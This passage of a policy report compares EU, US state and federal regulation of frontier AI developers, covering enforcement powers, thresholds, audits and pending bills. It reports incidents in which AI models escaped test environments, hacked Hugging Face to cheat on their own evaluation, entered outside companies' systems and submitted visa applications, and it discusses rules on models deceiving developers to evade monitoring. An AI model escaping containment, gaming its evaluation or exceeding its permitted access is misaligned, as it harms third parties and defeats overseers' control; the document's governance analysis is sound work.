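The Commission can first demand documents and information from the developer of such a model. If what it receives is insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface or the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during this process, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

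A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to fines for refusing a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

Orrick (2024), a law firm, notes that the Act gives the Commission no direct power over model developers to conduct interviews or inspect premises, although the Commission has both powers under the EU's rules for large online platforms. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3.

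The AI Office has a small staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first large test came from incidents that happened before the powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks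 with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Soares adds that the Commission asked how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

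OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October, the day of its special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, that one topic of the first requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

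*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked more questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as confirming only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation of either company. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the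 systems of three companies during a test, but the reported plans do not mention it.

### Models in research and internal use

Any case against the two companies will have to address the basic objection that the Act may not apply to models still in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out those in research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

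The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies over a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this view because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A duty to reduce the risks of development would achieve little if it started only after development ended.

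The testing exclusion's exception for "testing in real world conditions" offers only a weak further argument that the exclusion does not apply when an agent hacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, to collect data outside a simulated environment. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly because neither company planned to run its test on other people's servers.

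The case seems reasonably strong for a model that the developer already sells or sells later, because an assessment covering the model's whole life would include how the developer contained it during tests. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Commission may still be able to reach such a model, because its guidelines treat everything that a developer builds from the same main training run as one model. The developer's duties for a version on the market could therefore extend to an unreleased version. The presence of Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, may also help the Commission.

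The same uncertainty affects models that companies use internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could choose never to release a model. Pistillo is especially concerned about developers using their best models to design and train the next ones. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which would make little sense if all internal use were exempt.

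The Act's preamble suggests that the model duties apply to some internal uses. It says they do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a developer's commercial products might be essential to them, while one that sorts staff holiday requests would not be. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and a court could give more weight to the exclusions in the articles. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by naming internal use explicitly.

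### Whether the tier is too wide

Critics in industry argue that the rules cover too much. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The tier was meant for the most advanced models, but its threshold of 10^25 FLOP also covers models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from 2024 and is now far behind the frontier.

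A developer can already try to rebut the presumption, the Code lets it reuse earlier work for models that are no more dangerous, and the Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. But all three depend on the AI Office acting quickly, and the Act makes rebuttal an exception that the developer has to prove. If dozens of ordinary models cross 10^25 FLOP, raising the threshold would be better than arguing about them one at a time. The cost of a tier that is somewhat too wide also seems modest for now, because companies that can afford a training run of that size can usually afford the paperwork.

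Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not narrow the tier. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which was meant to simplify the Act, postponed duties for high-risk systems. It also added a ninth banned practice, which covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The official text of Articles 51 and 52, updated to July 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the same procedure, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

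The Omnibus does affect frontier developers in another way, because one of its aims, according to the European Commission, is to bring oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models into the AI Office. One office could then examine a product and its model together, which partly addresses Sexton's concern that a product that lets a model operate a computer has its own risks. The change may also matter for inspections, because the limit Orrick describes does not apply when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale.

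### Whether enforcement is too weak

Other critics accept the tier but doubt that anyone will enforce it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told his readers that information requests "on their own are not enough". An open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asks the Commission to follow up such requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's newsletter, the letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

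Withdrawing a model may also achieve less than it seems. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit would rather have regulators specify future safeguards, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the fault. That would be a more useful remedy for the summer's escapes than a sales ban, because the model involved was not on sale.

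A Commission spokesperson replied in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers are in place but says the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political backing to use them. It is also early to call the record a failure, because the powers are four months old and the Commission must normally hear a company before taking a measure against it.

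The verification problem will not go away with time, however. The Commission can test a model's abilities once it has access, but Ansari found that the EU has no independent technical way to check reported training compute. The AI Office has 36 evaluators and more than 30 companies to question, or about one evaluator per company.

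## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature tried to regulate frontier developers more strictly than the EU does. According to CSIS, its bill, SB 1047, covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as fine-tuned models that took at least 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid critical harms such as mass casualties, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board.

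Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that leaving out small models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

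SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, addresses neither objection. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applies regardless of where customers use a model. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create catastrophic risk, although only a new law could have brought them into the tier. The final text states only that such developers may pose a significant risk in future and that legislators may then need to act.

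The burden on developers changed much more. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it has no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no mandatory audit.

### The two tiers in SB 53

SB 53 covers two tiers of developers, and its revenue test only separates the upper tier from the lower one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave when Newsom signed it. Some accounts merge the tiers or get the start date wrong. CSIS, for instance, says the law covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue and starts in January 2027.

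A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so the law does not cover a business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

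| Subject | Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | (no duty) | Write, publish and follow one, review it yearly, and justify material changes within 30 days |
| New or substantially modified models | Publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
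| Internal use of models | (no duty) | Send the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | (same duty) |
| Public statements | Avoid materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Avoid them about its compliance with its framework |
| Safety staff | Not silence or punish those who report serious dangers | Give them an anonymous internal channel |

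The framework has to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights and uses outside assessors, among other things. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so developers have a reason to promise as little as possible. Publication creates some pressure to promise more, because anyone can compare companies' promises.

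Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't. Safety staff can sue developers of either size for retaliation.

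### Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
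- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes more. If a model defrauded two million people of $600 each in unconnected scams, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but probably no single incident would come near the threshold.

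California's list of reportable incidents is narrower still. Developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report the same theft.

Developers must also report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer must report it when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception rule is the most likely to cover an event such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could argue that the models had not deceived OpenAI itself, or that the breach was far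 from catastrophic.

### How New York and Illinois differ from California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one close to California's SB 53. Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

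All three laws use the same two tiers and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an emerging common model for the states. The official texts, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, show the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
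|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
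| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The enrolled text of the Illinois bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, although CSIS lists the deadline as 15 days, the same as California's. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start on discovery. If a developer discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, with enough evidence to be reasonably sure of it, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California by 16 March. From 2027, California's extra time will make little difference to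 a developer that operates in all three states, because it will have to meet the shorter deadline anyway.

New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. This registration differs from a licence because neither law lets the state refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a large developer. Registration may be more useful as a source of information. Both states must publish the names of the developers that file, so outsiders will learn which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

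New York's regulator can also write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to ask for more detail after an incident. The wording concerns information, so it probably does not allow the regulator to order outside audits.

Of the three laws, only California's was in force during 2026. The frameworks and model reports that developers produce under it are public, but incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, aggregated summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029. A developer could therefore have reported a serious incident to California's authorities in 2026 without the public learning of it.

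### How audit duties came and went

Legislators have repeatedly proposed outside audits and then dropped them. SB 1047 included an audit duty when Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 began without one. Its supporters added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, but the bill no longer included it when it reached Newsom. The California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the bill's late rewrite to amendments of 5 September.

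An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that they also removed the whistleblower protections. The California and New York laws now require large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but not to use them. A pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, takes the same approach. Michigan's H.B. 4668 still required audits when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026, but the bill was far from passage, and CSIS thought the requirement might not survive.

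Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

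The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. A developer whose framework allows a lot of risk could still get a clean report if it follows that framework. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself.

Even so, a compliance audit would improve on the other two states' laws, under which the attorney general may have no way to know that a company has ignored its own framework. Its weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

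CSIS worries that duties on evaluators, and penalties for breaking them, could discourage independent researchers from entering the field. The penalties in the enrolled Illinois text fall on developers, so this risk seems smaller than CSIS suggests, and a shortage of people with the required expertise is more likely. The 2028 start gives audit firms time to recruit, but it also gives opponents time to seek repeal or a federal law that overrides the audit duty.

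### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor company thresholds partly because they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

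They also expect compute to become harder to count. States have to decide whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point, or the computing done by a model that keeps learning after release. If states decide differently, a model could be covered in one state but not in another. This has not happened so far, because California, New York and Illinois define the count in the same words, but New York's regulator could interpret those words differently.

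The next step in the argument is that no other property of models would work better. Dangerous properties are difficult to define and likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that waited for clear proof of danger would also come too late to help governments gather evidence. This is a persuasive argument against relying on capability tests alone, but it does not rule out using them to add models that a first filter missed.

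Ball and Ramakrishnan's remaining premises concern companies. They say a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is closer to banking, because developers must keep defending a model against new attacks after release. They also argue that legislators can keep track of companies more easily than models, since only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

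The banking comparison is a good reason to regulate a company's conduct, but it does not show that the threshold must also be based on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a compute threshold combined with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. The case for a company threshold therefore rests mainly on the claims that compute is a poor proxy and that spending is easier to track. The first claim is well supported, while the second is plausible for the largest developers but weaker for firms that catch up while spending little.

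The three state laws are already close to this intermediate design. They cover developers based on the compute used to train their models, assign them to tiers by revenue, and include internal governance and internal use in the framework. Some provisions still focus on models, however. The framework's security item concerns model weights, so a company could satisfy it while leaving a valuable algorithm poorly guarded.

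The laws also require a new report for each "substantially modified" model, and largely let the developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having developers disclose new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, with extra reports before major decisions. The quarterly summaries on internal use are a small step toward regular disclosure.

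### Companies that fit the tests badly

If a start-up with 30 employees used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that gave real help with making a pathogen, none of the three state laws would apply. Nor would a rule limited to developers that spend at least $1 billion on research. The EU could at least consider designating the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few firms had such models, legislators could write separate rules for those firms. If many did, governments might consider restricting who can possess them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear for personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

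A new laboratory with rich investors might spend $2 billion a year on research and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but have little revenue. The states would put it in the lower tier, where it needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalty for failing to report an incident. A spending test would cover it fully. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is clearly better here, because a company that can spend $2 billion on research can afford to write a safety framework.

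Neither the state laws nor the spending test covers a company for its wealth alone. Both exclude a bank with $50 billion in revenue that only buys access to models. They differ on a technology group that spends $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose AI but has never trained a model above 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the spending test would cover this group, and it would do so even if the group's models were mediocre. That seems acceptable for light duties, since the group may hold valuable algorithms and could reach the frontier with its next model.

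A developer could not escape the state laws by splitting itself up and moving sales to another subsidiary, because the laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a parent company with $900 million is a large frontier developer if its model passes the compute test. An outside investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no rule for combining companies under common control, but they point out that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar evasion in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few companies.

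A developer trying to evade the law would have a better chance if it split the training itself between affiliates. One affiliate could do the main run with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither affiliate would have used more than 10^26 on its own. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but has no similar rule for their compute, so the developer could argue that neither affiliate is a frontier developer. A court might well reject such an obvious manoeuvre. The argument would be weaker in New York and Illinois, because their laws define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

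## Federal oversight in the United States

Congress has passed no law that places safety duties on frontier developers as a group, but the federal government oversees several of them through testing agreements, an executive order and a one-page accord, all formally voluntary. No published rule determines which companies this oversight covers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under President Trump. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release, according to CSIS. The tests examine what a model can do and what that means for national security.

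The Trump administration spent its first year removing AI rules, but it grew more worried about AI in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would let developers release such models to the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June did not include this requirement.

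### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws, and its third section deals with new frontier models. The process has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
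2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that plans to give partners a model on 1 March 2027 could give the government access from 30 January, and the public might get the model in April. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

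The order bars using this section to require a licence or any other permission to release a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it voluntary in form but notes that it sets up many lasting procedures, including the NSA's tests and the review period before release. A later administration, or Congress, could make the same process compulsory with little new design.

The order's threshold measures a dangerous ability directly, as critics of training-compute thresholds have asked. A small model that is very good at breaking into computers could qualify, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI might still discover that ability if the developer had a testing agreement.

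### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for developers. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The civil-liberties group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October, the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged or internal government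 discussions. The last exemption would be hard to defend for a finished document that officials had already shown to companies.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. But neither reason justifies hiding who runs the process, how long it takes or how a developer can appeal. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential but asked for its standards, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress.

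The letter also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) states that these companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Developers that publish their weights are at a particular disadvantage because they cannot take them back if the government objects after release, so they would have to ask in advance, under a procedure they may never have seen.

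### Whether the government is holding back releases

ARI, which campaigns for federal regulation, makes the stronger claim in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

There is strong evidence that the criteria are unspecified. The NSA's threshold is classified, and the framework is unpublished. More than two months after the framework was completed, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

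There is much less evidence that the government is "regularly preventing" releases. The clearest public case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June after a private Commerce Department letter restricted foreign access to it (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*). The model had already been on sale for several days, so even in this case the government did not prevent a release.

Other observers do agree with ARI about how the system works. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Delays would also be easy to miss, since a company that postponed a launch after talking privately with officials would have little reason to announce it. The government has probably influenced some release dates, but the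 public record does not show that it regularly stops releases.

The June order gives officials no power to hold models back. To do so, they would need to use another law, such as export control legislation, or rely on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. A company that disagreed with an informal request would have no formal decision to challenge in court.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

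On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Some lists name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead.) Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the accord, telling the federal government to adopt the term. In December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". The term does not distinguish frontier developers from other companies, since this wording covers even a shop with a customer-service chatbot.

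The Accord is only one page long. It asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including evaluation by outsiders and supervision by independent board members, and mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

The Accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

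| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

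The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive the first findings in 2028 and still meet the hiring deadline.

The Accord's auditors could start a year before Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028. But the Accord's list of pledges has no equivalent of the Illinois rules on auditors' independence, access to documents and publication. Those rules do more to make an audit credible than an early start does. A company that lied about meeting its pledges might still break the law, because California prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

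The Super Intelligence Force has also begun handling incidents. Its first action followed a case in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the force had told AI companies to report incidents. A company that reports an incident to the federal government must still report it separately to California if it meets the state's definition.

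### What puts a company in the federal tier

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have CAISI agreements and signed the Accord. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in June. Only the government and the developers know which models, if any, the NSA has designated.

A company enters the federal tier by agreeing to join, or because officials judge one of its models important to national security. These criteria are loose. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, signed and Microsoft did not, and no published test of frontier AI development explains the difference.

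Unlike a fixed threshold, this flexibility would let officials approach a company whose small model turned out to be dangerous, even if the model was below 10^26 FLOP, and stop paying attention to a large but mediocre one. But a new developer cannot tell in advance whether the government will want to review its model, and the public cannot tell whether the government treats competitors alike. A company that does not join also has no federal duty to do any of this, even if its models are as capable as those of the companies that joined.

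### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim and colleagues consider three proposals serious as of early December:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised since July.
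- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy.

Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Anthropic circulated its own draft confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. ARI's blueprint is another useful comparison because it sets out a complete federal system.

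| Proposal | Power to block a model | Evaluators | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, a developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government staff inside the companies | Leaves stronger laws in force |
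| Anthropic's draft | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Overrides some laws |
| ARI's blueprint | Emergency orders, which lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Government first, accredited private firms later | Federal compliance satisfies equal or weaker state rules |

All of these target the most advanced models, but they differ in which developers they cover. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, imposed duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said it would focus on a "handful of companies". ARI would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100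 million on training in the past year. The spending test would fully cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the three state laws leave in their lower tier. ARI would also have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

The proposals differ most in what happens when the government and a developer disagree. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the developer had approval, so a slow regulator would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. ARI's emergency orders would take effect at once and stay in force for a limited time while a court considered them. Anthropic's draft would put the burden on the government, and a model would presumably remain available until the government convinced a judge. That would protect developers against arbitrary decisions, but it could be too slow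 to stop a model that was already helping people attack computer systems.

If the revised FRONTIER Act lets the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding standard for what is safe enough, developers may find the government's decisions almost as hard to predict as they do now. A statute would at least give them a formal decision to challenge.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, which would settle a question about internal use that the EU's AI Act leaves open. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could apply to an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company. And it would let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues point out that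 this, combined with a power to require human oversight, would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the delayed measures would begin in September 2028.

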